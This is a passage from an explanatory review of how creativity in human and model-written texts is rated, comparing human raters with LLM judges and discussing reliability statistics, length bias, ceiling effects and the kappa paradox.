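The Persian ratings point more toward error. On *CLIN*'s fluency scale, raters roughly count the clauses or ideas in a text, giving a 1 for one idea, a 2 for two, and a 3 for three or more. Taste should hardly affect this count, but the implied reliability of one rater was .16, the same as for overall creativity. Either the raters were hasty, or they understood "idea" differently, or nearly all the texts contained about the same number of ideas.

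Saretzki and colleagues also cite earlier findings that raters disagree more when they have a heavy workload and less when they have experience. The added disagreement under a heavy workload looks like error, since being tired is unlikely to change someone's taste. The effect of experience is harder to interpret, because experience might make raters more careful or teach them all to like the same things.

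### Experts and ordinary readers

Whether creative people and their audiences want the same things directly affects rankings of language models. Ismayilzada and colleagues collected stories from 60 people and 60 models. Each story had to use three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", in at most five sentences and avoid the obvious plot, such as posting a letter.

Two graduate students in psychology with creative-writing experience rated all 431 valid stories. They had no other part in the study and did not know which stories came from models. Ninety-six crowdworkers rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings for each, and the researchers took the median to limit the effect of extreme scores. The two groups came to opposite conclusions:

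| Average creativity rating (1 to 5) | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Crowdworkers | 2.45 | 3.65 |

If we averaged the two groups' ratings, human stories would score 3.02 and model stories 2.99, and we would conclude that people and models write equally creative stories, though hardly anyone in the study thought so. Ratings within each group were also fairly consistent, so a good reliability coefficient for one panel doesn't show whether a different kind of panel would give the same ranking.

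To find out what each group liked, the researchers predicted its ratings from computed features of the stories. The best predictor for experts was how much a story differed in meaning from the other stories written with the same three words. For crowdworkers it was the number of different words, and they gave lower ratings to stories that differed more from the rest. Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that complex language can create an illusion of creativity for untrained readers.

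That may be right, but the analysis did not account for whether a person or a model wrote each story. The models' stories were longer and more alike. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared in them 33 times, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories. A group that preferred human stories for any reason would therefore seem to value difference, and a group that preferred model stories would seem to value length. Predicting ratings separately for the human stories and the model stories would be a better test.

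The expert panel also had only two people, neither of them a professional author. The models ranged from very small ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models write. The finding that the two groups disagreed will stay useful for longer. A company that sells stories to the public might reasonably care about the crowdworkers' ratings, while a literary magazine would want the experts'.

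The experts may also have marked down stories they recognized as AI writing, as Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts could have done. When asked whether a person or a model had written a story, the experts were right 94% of the time and the crowdworkers 81%. The crowdworkers rated the model stories higher even though they could usually recognize them.

### What changes when readers know the author

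Researchers can measure the effect of knowing the author by showing the same text to different readers, telling some that a person wrote it and others that an AI system did. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University did this in *Bot or not*. They took three stories from literary magazines and collections and had ChatGPT write three counterparts. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, each of the 1,682 participants read one of the six stories with an authorship label that was sometimes false. An earlier version of the paper had 1,498 participants in this experiment.

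Readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). But readers also rated any story higher if they thought a person had written it. The highest scores therefore went to ChatGPT stories falsely labelled as human, according to Darth Sahara's *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (2026).

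The effect of the label is much more secure than the advantage for ChatGPT. Sears and Weisberg measured the label's effect by comparing readers of identical stories, so the quality of the stories can't explain it. ChatGPT's advantage depends on which three human stories they chose. In another experiment, Appel, Malecki and colleagues gave 380 readers stories by AI or by students without saying which was which. They found no difference in novelty or entertainment, and readers were less absorbed in the AI stories. Neither experiment supports a general ranking of people and models, and Sears and Weisberg's readers did not rate originality.

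In two follow-up experiments, participants read a human story and a ChatGPT story and guessed who had written them. They were right 39.93% of the time in one experiment (424 people) and 51.97% in the other (481 people), while random guessing would give 50%. The first figure is below chance, which suggests that readers noticed differences between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion.

This is far from the 81% that Ismayilzada and colleagues found for crowdworkers. Those crowdworkers read about 14 stories each, enough to notice repeated phrases, and the stories came from 60 models, some of them weak. Readers of a single pair of stories had less evidence. Researchers therefore can't assume that blinding worked because it worked in another study. To check, they can ask raters to guess the author after all the ratings are finished, although someone who disliked a story may guess "AI" for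 that reason.

The preference for human authors long predates these experiments. In earlier work cited in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), readers found the same metaphors more meaningful when they thought a famous poet had written them than when they thought a computer program had. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which an AI label lowered ratings whether a person or ChatGPT had written the story. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that several attempts to reduce this effect failed, and that readers saw the labeled texts as less authentic, which accounted for at least part of the lower ratings.

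The penalty also applied to texts that a person had written with a model's help, which is a particular problem for co-creativity scores. If a model improved a writer's stories by 0.4 points but raters who knew about the help took off 0.3, the measured benefit would be only 0.1.

A shared prejudice against AI writing raises the reliability coefficient, just as a shared preference for long answers does. For example, if ratings have a variance of 1, of which .25 comes from real quality and .75 from taste and error, two raters correlate at .25. If every rater is then told which half of the stories came from AI and takes one point off each of those stories, the penalty adds another .25 to the variance the raters share, assuming the two halves are equally good. Their correlation rises to (.25 + .25) ÷ 1.25 = .40, although they are no better at recognizing a good story.

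## Language models as raters

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many researchers use an LLM judge instead. They can check whether the judge gives the same scores when asked again, whether other models give similar scores, and whether people do. A judge can be very consistent and agree closely with other models but still agree poorly with people.

### Setting up a judge

A judge needs at least a prompt that contains the task, the outputs and a scale. Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, asked for a rating of each use of an object as a whole number from 1 to 5, and explained in the prompt that a creative use is both unexpected and feasible. Addis, Attanasi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence*, gave ChatGPT no definition of creativity because the human judges they compared it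 with had not received one. Moon and colleagues asked for separate ratings of originality, surprise and utility, and based their prompts on the instructions Stevenson and colleagues had given human raters.

A judge can score or rank outputs, and it can receive them one at a time or many at once. Al Rabeyah and colleagues tried several combinations with GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are all old models now. Each model wrote 15 uses for each of five objects, such as a paperclip. The same four models then judged the 60 uses for each object, either all in one prompt or in five groups of 12.

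The size of the group changed the scores. The table shows the average scores for the uses each model wrote when the researchers pushed it to be highly creative.

| Writer | Score in a list of 60 | Score in groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.83 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.28 | 3.53 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 4.25 |
| GPT-4 | 3.30 | 3.58 |

Claude's uses came first in the long list and GPT-4o's came first in the short ones, although the uses and the judges were the same. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs. But a judge that sees several outputs together probably compares them, as human raters do, so its scores partly depend on what else is in the batch.

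Reshuffling the batches can reduce this problem. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) shuffled their outputs, split them into batches of 25 and had the judge score every batch. They did this five times, with a new order each time, and averaged the five scores, so no output was always scored alongside the same others.

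Using a panel of several models limits the effect of any one model's quirks. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, used five judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek families. They mixed the answers from all experimental conditions in random order, which hid each answer's condition from the judges.

### Agreement with itself

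A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different scores. Setting the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero reduces the variation but doesn't remove it.

Addis and colleagues measured the variation by having ChatGPT 5.2 rate 30 works by creative professionals 20 times, in a fresh chat each time. Ten works were drawings made from three triangles, three squares and three circles, ten were calculations that got from 27 to 6, and ten were stories that used ten given words. Four people had rated the same works from 1 to 10.

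The researchers report Cronbach's alpha, which is different from Krippendorff's alpha. It equals the consistency ICC for scores averaged over all raters, or here over all runs. The table therefore also gives the reliability of one run and of one person, calculated by reversing the Spearman-Brown formula.

| Task | ChatGPT, 20 runs | ChatGPT, one run | Four people | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
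| Drawings | .996 | .93 | .90 | .70 |
| Calculations | .977 | .68 | .72 | .39 |
| Stories | .999 | .98 | .63 | .29 |

Scores from a single run were very stable for drawings and stories but much less stable for calculations. One calculation got an 8 in one run and a 4 in another.

The table compares ChatGPT with itself and people with each other, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT is a more reliable judge of stories than a person is. A person who rated the same stories twice might also be very consistent. A fair comparison would need repeat ratings from the human judges, which the study doesn't have.

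Consistency is also weak evidence that a score is right. ChatGPT gave seven of the ten stories exactly the same score in all 20 runs, so more runs would not change those scores. One of the seven got a 4 every time, which ranked it second from the bottom, while the human raters gave it an average of 7.0, which ranked it joint second from the top.

Other judges have been less stable. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu and colleagues report that when the same judge evaluated the same item three times, its evaluations were consistent only 40% of the time. How bad that is depends on the number of possible answers, since three random picks would all match 25% of the time with two options but only 4% with five.

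A judge's verdict should also not depend on how the question is worded. Lu and colleagues asked judges whether a solution to a practical problem was conventional, then whether it was unconventional. About 20% of the evaluations contradicted each other. Some of these contradictions would probably have occurred with identical wording, given how much the judges varied between runs. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to run each version several times and check whether verdicts differ more between versions than within them.

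In the same study, one score changed for a dubious reason. In the third round of a conversation about a research paper, Claude lowered its overall rating from 7 to 6 and mentioned that the conference accepted only 30% of submissions. The acceptance rate is not evidence of how original this paper is, though Lu and colleagues see the change as useful self-correction.

Some changes to a prompt have little effect on the scores. When Addis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration as well as overall creativity, the overall scores stayed about the same.

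### Agreement with other judges

Al Rabeyah and colleagues provide some of the most favorable evidence for LLM judges. Correlations between pairs of models, averaged over their four experiments, ranged from .77 to .87. The judges also agreed with a reference ranking, which the researchers call an "oracle", with correlations between .95 and .97 when they scored all 60 uses at once.

The oracle comes from the prompts that produced these uses, and no person rated any of them. For each object, a model wrote five common uses, five creative ones and five highly creative ones. Based on an earlier study of the same prompts, the researchers assumed that the uses really differed in creativity in that order.

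The assumption is reasonable on average but not for every use. One of GPT-4o's "highly creative" uses for a cotton swab was to make surgical sutures, which is hardly feasible, as a use is required to be. The judging is also somewhat circular, because the prompt for highly creative uses contains almost the same definition of creativity as the judges' prompt. The judges were therefore partly checking whether the writers had followed that definition.

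A judge can also get a high correlation on this test without telling creative uses from highly creative ones. The researchers averaged the scores for each group of five uses, which left 12 averages per object, four at each level. A judge got a perfect correlation if it ranked all the highly creative groups first, then the creative ones, then the common ones. Suppose a judge could recognize the common uses, such as removing earwax with a cotton swab, but put the other eight groups in random order. Its correlation with the oracle would still be .75 on average, above the .7 that the researchers count as high.

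Most of the judges did better than that, so they could usually distinguish the upper two levels as well. They did worse at ranking than at scoring. When they ranked all 60 uses, Gemini's correlation with the oracle fell to .77, and its correlation with GPT-4 was only .60. Asking for scores therefore seems safer than asking for one long ranking.

The researchers also found that the models did not favor their own answers, which is reassuring for comparisons between models. But all 300 uses came from models, so the study can't show whether the judges would prefer a model's answers to a person's.

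### Agreement with people

According to the abstract of their paper, Addis and colleagues found that replacing a human judge with ChatGPT "does not reduce inter-rater reliability". They removed one of the four people at a time, put one run of ChatGPT in that person's place and recalculated Cronbach's alpha. These are the results for the run that was most typical of the 20:

| Person replaced | All works | Drawings | Calculations | Stories |
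|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | .776 | .901 | .722 | .626 |
| Judge 1 | .773 | .915 | .695 | .763 |
| Judge 2 | .727 | .876 | .623 | .688 |
| Judge 3 | .796 | .894 | .780 | .517 |
| Judge 4 | .737 | .902 | .702 | .575 |

Across all 30 works, replacing a judge with ChatGPT lowered alpha in three of four cases and raised it in one. Alpha after a replacement averaged .758, a small loss. For stories, the change depended heavily on which judge was replaced. Alpha rose by .14 when ChatGPT replaced the first judge and fell by .11 when it replaced the third. It would be more accurate to say that replacing a judge does not reduce reliability much on average. All of these figures are imprecise because each task had only ten works.

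Alpha also doesn't measure how severely a rater scores. ChatGPT gave the calculations an average of 6.5, compared with 4.5 from the people. Replacing one of four people with ChatGPT would therefore raise a calculation's average by about half a point, but that shift alone would not change alpha. Addis and colleagues suggest that the higher scores may reflect a more inclusive attitude to technical creativity. They could equally reflect leniency, since there is no independent measure of how creative the calculations were.

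Comparing the rankings is a more direct test. The rank correlation between ChatGPT's average scores and the people's averages was .89 for drawings, .54 for calculations and .55 for stories. With only ten works, a correlation of .54 could reflect anything from no relationship to a very strong one.

Lyu and colleagues collected far more data, with 1,103 ideas from 293 people for solving two workplace problems and saving water. Three trained people and six models rated each idea from 1 to 7. The models' average rating correlated at .50 with the people's average rating. Correlations for individual models ranged from .41 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to .52 for GPT-4.1 mini. Several of the models were small, fast versions, so stronger models might do better.

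Whether .50 is good depends on how well a fourth person would have done. The reliability of one human rater was .45, and of the average of three, .71. If the fourth person were similar to the first three, then:

expected correlation = √(.45 × .71) = .57

GPT-4.1 mini therefore predicted the panel's average nearly as well as another trained person would have. That makes .52 a much better result than it first seems, though the model compares well partly because the people disagreed so much.

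Lyu and colleagues also examined why models and people differ. They took 26 features that earlier research had found people use to judge creativity, and asked each model how important each one was for a creative product. Models put novelty at the top and social context, such as a famous brand name, near the bottom. A feature was to count only if the whole confidence interval for its importance was above the middle of the scale. They report that 17 features counted for the models on average, but by this rule their table gives 11. The other six had an average above the middle, but not the whole interval.

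The models that rated more features as important also agreed more with people. This could be a coincidence, since there were only six models, or the more capable models may have been better at both tasks.

An experiment with 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter gives stronger evidence about the effect of context. Some of the 1,195 participants read a plain description of a product, while others read the same description plus one sentence about its social or market context. The extra sentence raised people's creativity ratings by 0.18 points on average, and by 0.33 points if it presented the product as fashionable. It changed the models' ratings by only 0.01 points. This difference is not obviously a fault in the models, because someone who wants to know how creative the product itself is might prefer a judge that ignores fashion.

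### The same judge on two tasks

Moon and colleagues used the model Qwen3.6-27B as their judge. They checked its ratings of 139 valid answers to the Alternative Uses Task against those of the two people who had rated the answers for Stevenson and colleagues. They mostly compare the judge's agreement with the two people's average rating to the people's agreement with each other. This slightly favors the judge, because an average is easier to agree with than one person. The table instead shows how well the judge agreed with one person at a time.

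| Consistency ICC | Judge and one person, average | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | .53 | .68 |
| Surprise | .49 | .79 |
| Utility | .39 | .70 |

The judge agreed with people most on originality and least on utility. The lower agreement on utility matters because Moon and colleagues argue that their invented personas make answers more original without making them much worse in other ways. Part of their evidence is that the judge's utility ratings fell by only 0.22 points, but people might have seen a larger drop or none.

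The same model did much worse on a different task. Moon and colleagues had it rate the quality of 750 answers to open-ended requests. About 25 people had already rated each answer. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of only .16 with the people's average. When the researchers split the people into two halves, the ratings from each half correlated at .62.

Even so, the judge was within one point of the rounded average of the human ratings for 84% of the answers. Most of the averages were near the top of the five-point scale, so a judge that gave every answer a 4 would also be within a point most of the time, without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. A rank correlation is more useful for comparing systems.

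Lu and colleagues found similarly weak agreement for research papers. The judges' scores for a paper's contribution correlated at .159 with the conference reviewers' scores, and the best model reached only .234. The judges scored introductions, whereas reviewers normally read whole papers and also disagree with one another. It would help to know how well one reviewer's scores predict another's, as with the fourth rater above.

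Fixed cutoffs can make a judge look worse than it is. Lu and colleagues counted a story as creative if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three of the 300 stories passed. All three were human-written, but the other 147 human stories failed, so the judge correctly separated human from model-written stories just 51% of the time. Yet its average score was higher for human stories (2.69) than for model-written ones (2.02). Given the spread of the scores, and assuming they follow a bell curve, the judge would score a random human story above a random model-written one about 76% of the time.

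### When judges share a mistake

Averaging several judges' scores cancels their errors only if the errors are independent. Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers train them in similar ways, so they may well make the same mistakes.

The results from Lyu and colleagues suggest that this happens. The six models' scores correlated with people's scores at .46 on average. If the models' errors had been independent, averaging their scores should have raised the correlation to about .71, but it rose only to .50, lower than the best single model's correlation. If the models' scores were about equally spread out, this implies that they correlated with each other at about .8. The models agreed with each other much more than they agreed with people, so adding a seventh similar model would have improved the correlation very little.

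Judges could easily share a bias toward length. If two judges give longer answers higher scores, and length explains 30% of the variance in each judge's scores, the scores will correlate at .30 even if they have nothing else in common.

Fan and colleagues used five judges, which agreed closely. Across 680 answers, the rank correlation between pairs of judges averaged .77, and the lowest was .675, between Claude and DeepSeek. Llama 3.3 wrote the answers, which listed uses for a brick or improvements to a stapler. The researchers expected length to be a problem, so they told the judges to rate the quality of the ideas rather than the length.

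The instruction to disregard length conflicts with the rubric, because two of the rubric's four dimensions are fluency (the number of ideas) and elaboration (their detail). A longer answer will usually score higher on both, even if the judge follows the rubric perfectly. If length is meant to be irrelevant, the rubric should leave out those two dimensions.

To see how much agreement is left once length is held constant, researchers can calculate a partial correlation:

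partial correlation = (r − a × b) ÷ √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

Here, r is the correlation between the two judges, and a and b are each judge's correlation with length. If length explained 30% of the variance in each judge's scores, a × b would be .30, and a correlation of .77 would fall to (.77 − .30) ÷ .70 = .67. The judges would still agree well about answers of the same length. But the calculation removes only the effect of length, not of other preferences the judges share, such as for polished wording.

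Fan and colleagues found that asking Llama to reason before answering raised its scores on the brick task by 1.52 points. All five judge models ranked the experimental conditions in the same order, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge. But no people rated these answers, so the result could still reflect a bias that all five models share.

The risk is greater when researchers use the same judge to improve a system and to test it. Fan and colleagues had GPT-5 score a set of answers and looked for a pattern in Llama's internal activity that went with high scores. They then strengthened that pattern while Llama wrote new answers. GPT-5's average score for the new answers ranged from about 4.0 to 8.2, depending on how much they strengthened the pattern. The answers may have become more creative, or just more like what GPT-5 scores highly. Human raters, or at least a judge that wasn't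 used to find the pattern, could help show which happened.

### Correcting a judge's scores

The most useful correction is to have people rate a random sample of outputs from every system. For each system, the researcher calculates the average gap between the people's scores and the judge's scores in the sample, then adds the gap to the judge's average for all the outputs. In this invented example, the judge scored 1,000 outputs per system and people scored 100 of them:

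| | Judge's average | People minus judge | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3.9 | −0.5 | 3.4 |
| System B | 3.6 | −0.1 | 3.5 |

The judge overrates both systems, but it overrates A more, perhaps because A writes longer answers. The correction reverses the ranking. If the researcher had pooled the two samples and used one gap for both systems, A would have stayed ahead.

The corrected averages are estimates, because the gaps come from samples. If the gaps within each system have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.09 for each corrected average and about 0.13 for the difference between the systems. A difference of 0.1 is therefore too small to show that B is better, but it does show that A's original lead of 0.3 was not trustworthy.

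The judge's scores make the human sample go further, but by how much depends on their correlation with the people's scores. In the best case, when the judge has scored many more outputs than the people have and the researcher weights its scores optimally, the sample is worth:

effective number of human-rated outputs = actual number ÷ (1 − r²)

If a model's ratings correlate at .50 with people's, a sample of 100 human ratings is worth about 133. At .80 it is worth about 278, and at the .16 that Moon and colleagues found for open-ended requests, about 103. A judge that agrees only moderately with people saves much less human work than its speed suggests. The correlation has to be measured on the task at hand, because a judge that does well on one task can do badly on another.

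Length is easiest to control before anyone rates the outputs. Al Rabeyah and colleagues limited each use to five words, as did Moon and colleagues. This removes most of the problem but also rules out ideas that take longer to explain. If the outputs already exist, researchers can adjust the scores for length statistically. This can overcorrect, because some answers are longer for a good reason. People may also prefer longer answers, so the sample rated by people is a better guide to how much of the judge's preference for length to remove.

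A panel can also mix a person with several models. The results from Lyu and colleagues can be used to estimate how well different panels would track the judgment shared by the human raters in that study. The estimates assume that each person's individual errors are unrelated to the models' errors, and that a mixed panel weights the person and the models' average equally.

| Panel | Estimated correlation with the people's shared judgment |
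|---|---|
| Six models | .59 |
| One person | .67 |
| One person and six models | .76 |
| Two people | .79 |
| Three people | .84 |

Adding the six models' ratings to one person's helps almost as much as adding a second person's. The models' errors differ from the person's, which matters more than the number of models. Replacing the last person with models would be a mistake, because the correlation would drop from .76 to .59.

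Researchers can also correct for differences between judges, as *AGC-Bench* does for leniency. More elaborate statistical models estimate how well each judge distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, and give more weight to the judges that do it well. Without human ratings, these estimates can be based only on how the judges agree with one another. If four of five judges give higher scores to long answers, the model will treat the fifth as unreliable and give it less weight, even if its scores agree best with people's.

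## Ceiling effects and narrow ranges

A judge that gives every system full marks can't rank them, however consistent its scores are. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Alessandro Tutone and two colleagues collected 200 short stories, 100 by Reddit users and 20 each by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. People and an LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions without being told who had written them.

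The judge gave all 100 AI stories a 5 for creativity, originality, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency and value. The table shows the average ratings on six of the dimensions.

| | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
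| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

The judge gave GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3 the same perfect average for creativity, so its scores can't show whether GPT-5.2 wrote better stories. This is a ceiling effect, in which scores bunch at the top of the scale and better and worse outputs look alike. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom.

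Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge, Llama, has a "self-preference" for AI writing. Llama wrote none of the stories, so this would be a preference for AI text in general. The novelty scores support their conclusion, since the judge rated the AI stories 0.70 points higher than the human stories, while people rated them only 0.15 higher. The creativity scores can't show whether the judge has this preference. Its gap was 0.10 points and people's was 0.11, but its average for the human stories was already 4.90, which left no room for a larger gap however strong its preference.

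The judge's instructions may have helped cause the ceiling. People used a scale from "poor" to "excellent", but the judge's anchors described how strong the evidence was. A 5 meant "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect", and a 4 meant good evidence with minor weaknesses. A story with one plainly creative twist could earn a 5 on this scale even if the rest was ordinary.

Usefulness scores may have stayed below the ceiling because of the judge's template. Usefulness depends on whether the story fits its writing prompt, but the template has no place for the prompt and includes an instruction to give a 3 when a text is too ambiguous to judge.

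The judge's scores for the human stories varied a little, so Tutone and colleagues could compare them with people's scores. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Of the 11 dimensions, elaboration had the highest tau, at .31. Tau was .23 for creativity and .01 for surprise. The correlation can't be calculated for the AI stories' creativity, because the judge gave them all the same score.

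Each story had only about 2.2 human ratings, so their averages were also noisy. If one rater's reliability was .25, as for the drawings in *PainterBench*, the average of 2.2 raters would have a reliability of about .42. Even a judge whose scores matched each story's true quality would then correlate at only √.42 = .65 with the human averages, or about .45 in Kendall's tau. A tau of .23 is still well below that. The Creativity Index, which needs no judge, did no better, as its rank correlation with people's creativity ratings was .07.

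Results from one judge with one prompt are weak evidence about other judges, and Llama 3.3 is an old model. People's ratings also have problems. The human and AI stories answered different prompts. The raters, 91% of whom were native Italian speakers, could read everything in Italian, but Gemini had translated the human stories, so some of the ratings may partly reflect its prose. These problems weaken the finding that people thought the two sets were about equally creative, but they don't affect the judge's perfect scores.

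### Smaller gaps and false gaps

A ceiling hides more of a strong system's quality than of a weak one's. Suppose that on a scale with no top, outputs from system A would average 4.8 and outputs from system B would average 5.6, both with a standard deviation of 1 and a bell-shaped distribution. Now cut every score above 5 down to 5:

| | System A | System B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with no ceiling | 4.80 | 5.60 | 0.80 |
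| Average with a ceiling at 5 | 4.49 | 4.83 | 0.34 |
| Share of scores at 5 | 42% | 73% | 31 points |

The second row comes from this formula, where m is the average with no ceiling, Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point and φ is the curve's height there:

average with ceiling = 5 − (5 − m) × Φ(5 − m) − φ(5 − m)

More than half of the gap disappears. The scores also become less spread out, so the gap shrinks less in standard deviations, from 0.80 to 0.63.

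A ceiling can also reverse a ranking. Without the ceiling, a third system, C, would average 4.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.3. That is below A's average, but C rarely goes above 5, so the ceiling only lowers its average to 4.59, which is now ahead of A's 4.49. Some of A's outputs are much better than anything C produces, but they can't score above 5. If people's work varies more than a model's, a ceiling will make people look worse by comparison.

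Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, simulated this problem for people who take the same test twice. In one set of simulations, the true average didn't change, but the second scores were 1.5 times as spread out. An ordinary t-test should wrongly report a change about 5% of the time. With 100 people, it did so 18% of the time when 10% of the first scores were at the ceiling, and 46% of the time when 30% were. With 500 people and 30% at the ceiling, the rate was 99%. The rate rose with sample size because the ceiling had created a gap between the two averages, and a t-test is more likely to detect a gap in a larger sample.

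Judges can shrink the gaps between scores without reaching the top of the scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), automated judges scored traits of essays such as grammar and cohesion. For each one-point increase in the human score, the judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points. Noise in the human scores accounts for some of this, but by the paper's calculation, the scores of a judge as noisy as one human rater would still have risen by more than 0.50 points. This compression doesn't change a ranking if it affects all systems equally, but it makes a given gap harder to distinguish from noise.

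### Lower reliability from equally good raters

Reliability depends on how large the real differences between outputs are relative to the raters' errors, so it falls when the outputs become more alike, even if the raters are just as careful. This is called restriction of range, and a ceiling is only one possible cause. If every model in a study writes competent stories, the stories may differ little even when the scale leaves plenty of room for higher scores.

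Suppose that five raters score each output and that one rater's error variance is 0.5. Averaging five raters reduces the error variance to 0.1.

| | Varied outputs | Similar outputs |
|---|---|---|
| True variance | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Error variance of the average | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reliability of the average | 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = .83 | 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = .50 |
| Typical error of an output's average | 0.32 points | 0.32 points |

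The last row shows that the averages are equally precise in both studies. But an error of 0.32 points matters more when the outputs themselves typically differ by about that much. The researchers would need 25 raters to bring the reliability for the similar outputs back to .83.

A low coefficient is therefore not enough evidence for replacing the raters. A narrow range may also have lowered agreement on the landing pages of Hopkins and colleagues, where agreement fell as the models' average scores moved closer together. One check is to have the same raters score a few outputs that clearly differ in quality. If agreement is high for those, the narrow range is probably the main problem.

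A narrow range of scores can also lower a judge's correlation with people's scores. In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti and colleagues compared people's scores with those of several automatic raters on 4,813 uses for a shoe and a fork. Scores from OCSAI, a language model trained to rate such answers, correlated with people's scores at .28 across all answers but at .59 for students' answers alone. People's scores varied more for the students' answers than for ChatGPT-4o's, which could explain part of the difference.

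### A narrow range with an ICC of .93

In that study, two trained human coders rated originality from 1 to 5, and 94% of their scores were exactly 2. Only 19 of the 4,813 answers got a 4 or more. This makes groups almost as hard to compare as a floor effect would, although it isn't quite one because the coders could have given 1s.

The intraclass correlation was still .93 even though the scores varied so little, so the error must have been tiny. In the previous example, the error stayed the same while the range shrank. Here, the high correlation implies that the coders differed on only about one or two answers in a hundred, if they never differed by more than a point. They almost always agreed that an answer was a 2, and they agreed on most of the few that weren't. That doesn't establish that the thousands of answers scored 2 were equally original.

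Domanti and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4o with the more and less creative halves of 81 students. They split the students separately for each rater, using that rater's scores, so the more creative half was certain to score higher. The last row gives the ratings of ChatGPT-4o's answers after the researchers cut each one down to its core idea.

| Rater | ChatGPT-4o's answers | Less creative students | More creative students |
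|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| OCSAI | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| CLAUS, another trained model | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 |
| ChatGPT-4o, core ideas only | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 |

All the human averages are within 0.15 points of each other. With thousands of answers, even the 0.03-point gap between ChatGPT-4o and the less creative students was statistically significant (p = .048), but it's too small to matter to anyone choosing between ideas.

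The automatic raters produced larger gaps and a different winner. ChatGPT-4o spread its ratings most widely, with no more than 20% at any one value. But its average rating of its own answers fell by 1.43 points when the researchers removed the elaboration, so much of that spread came from how detailed the answers were. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* lists the spread of a judge's scores as a rough proxy for how well the judge separates models. The proxy is only rough because a judge can also spread its scores widely by measuring the wrong thing, such as level of detail.

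### High agreement and a kappa below zero

Kappa and other coefficients that correct for chance can collapse when nearly all outputs get the same score. Suppose that two raters decide whether each of 100 outputs passes a test:

| | Rater 2 passes it | Rater 2 fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 passes it | 90 | 5 |
| Rater 1 fails it | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90% of the outputs. Each of them passes 95, so by chance they would both pass 90.25% and both fail 0.25%, which adds up to 90.5%. Kappa is then:

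kappa = (.90 − .905) ÷ (1 − .905) = −.05

If they had instead agreed on 45 passes and 45 fails, with the other ten outputs still split five each way, agreement would also be 90%, but kappa would be .80. The "kappa paradox" is that kappa can be low even when agreement is high. Krippendorff's alpha has the same problem and is also −.05 in the first case.

Published studies contain similar results. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two raters scoring summaries of legal issues gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet their weighted kappa was −.11. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of academic writing, a few disagreements were enough to make alpha negative on criteria that were rarely failed.

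*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes. Raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for the first and on all 14 for the second. The second zero can't be right, because when raters agree on everything, kappa is 1 if they use at least two scores and undefined (0 ÷ 0) if they use only one. Some software may print a zero in the undefined case.

*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes a dispute among researchers over whether the paradox is a fault in kappa. The statistician Kilem Gwet objects that kappa uses all the ratings to estimate chance agreement, as if raters had made all of them at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when the things being rated are very alike.

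Gwet's alternative, AC1, estimates chance agreement for two categories as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average pass rate. In the first example, chance agreement is 2 × .95 × .05 = .095, so AC1 is (.90 − .095) ÷ (1 − .095) = .89.

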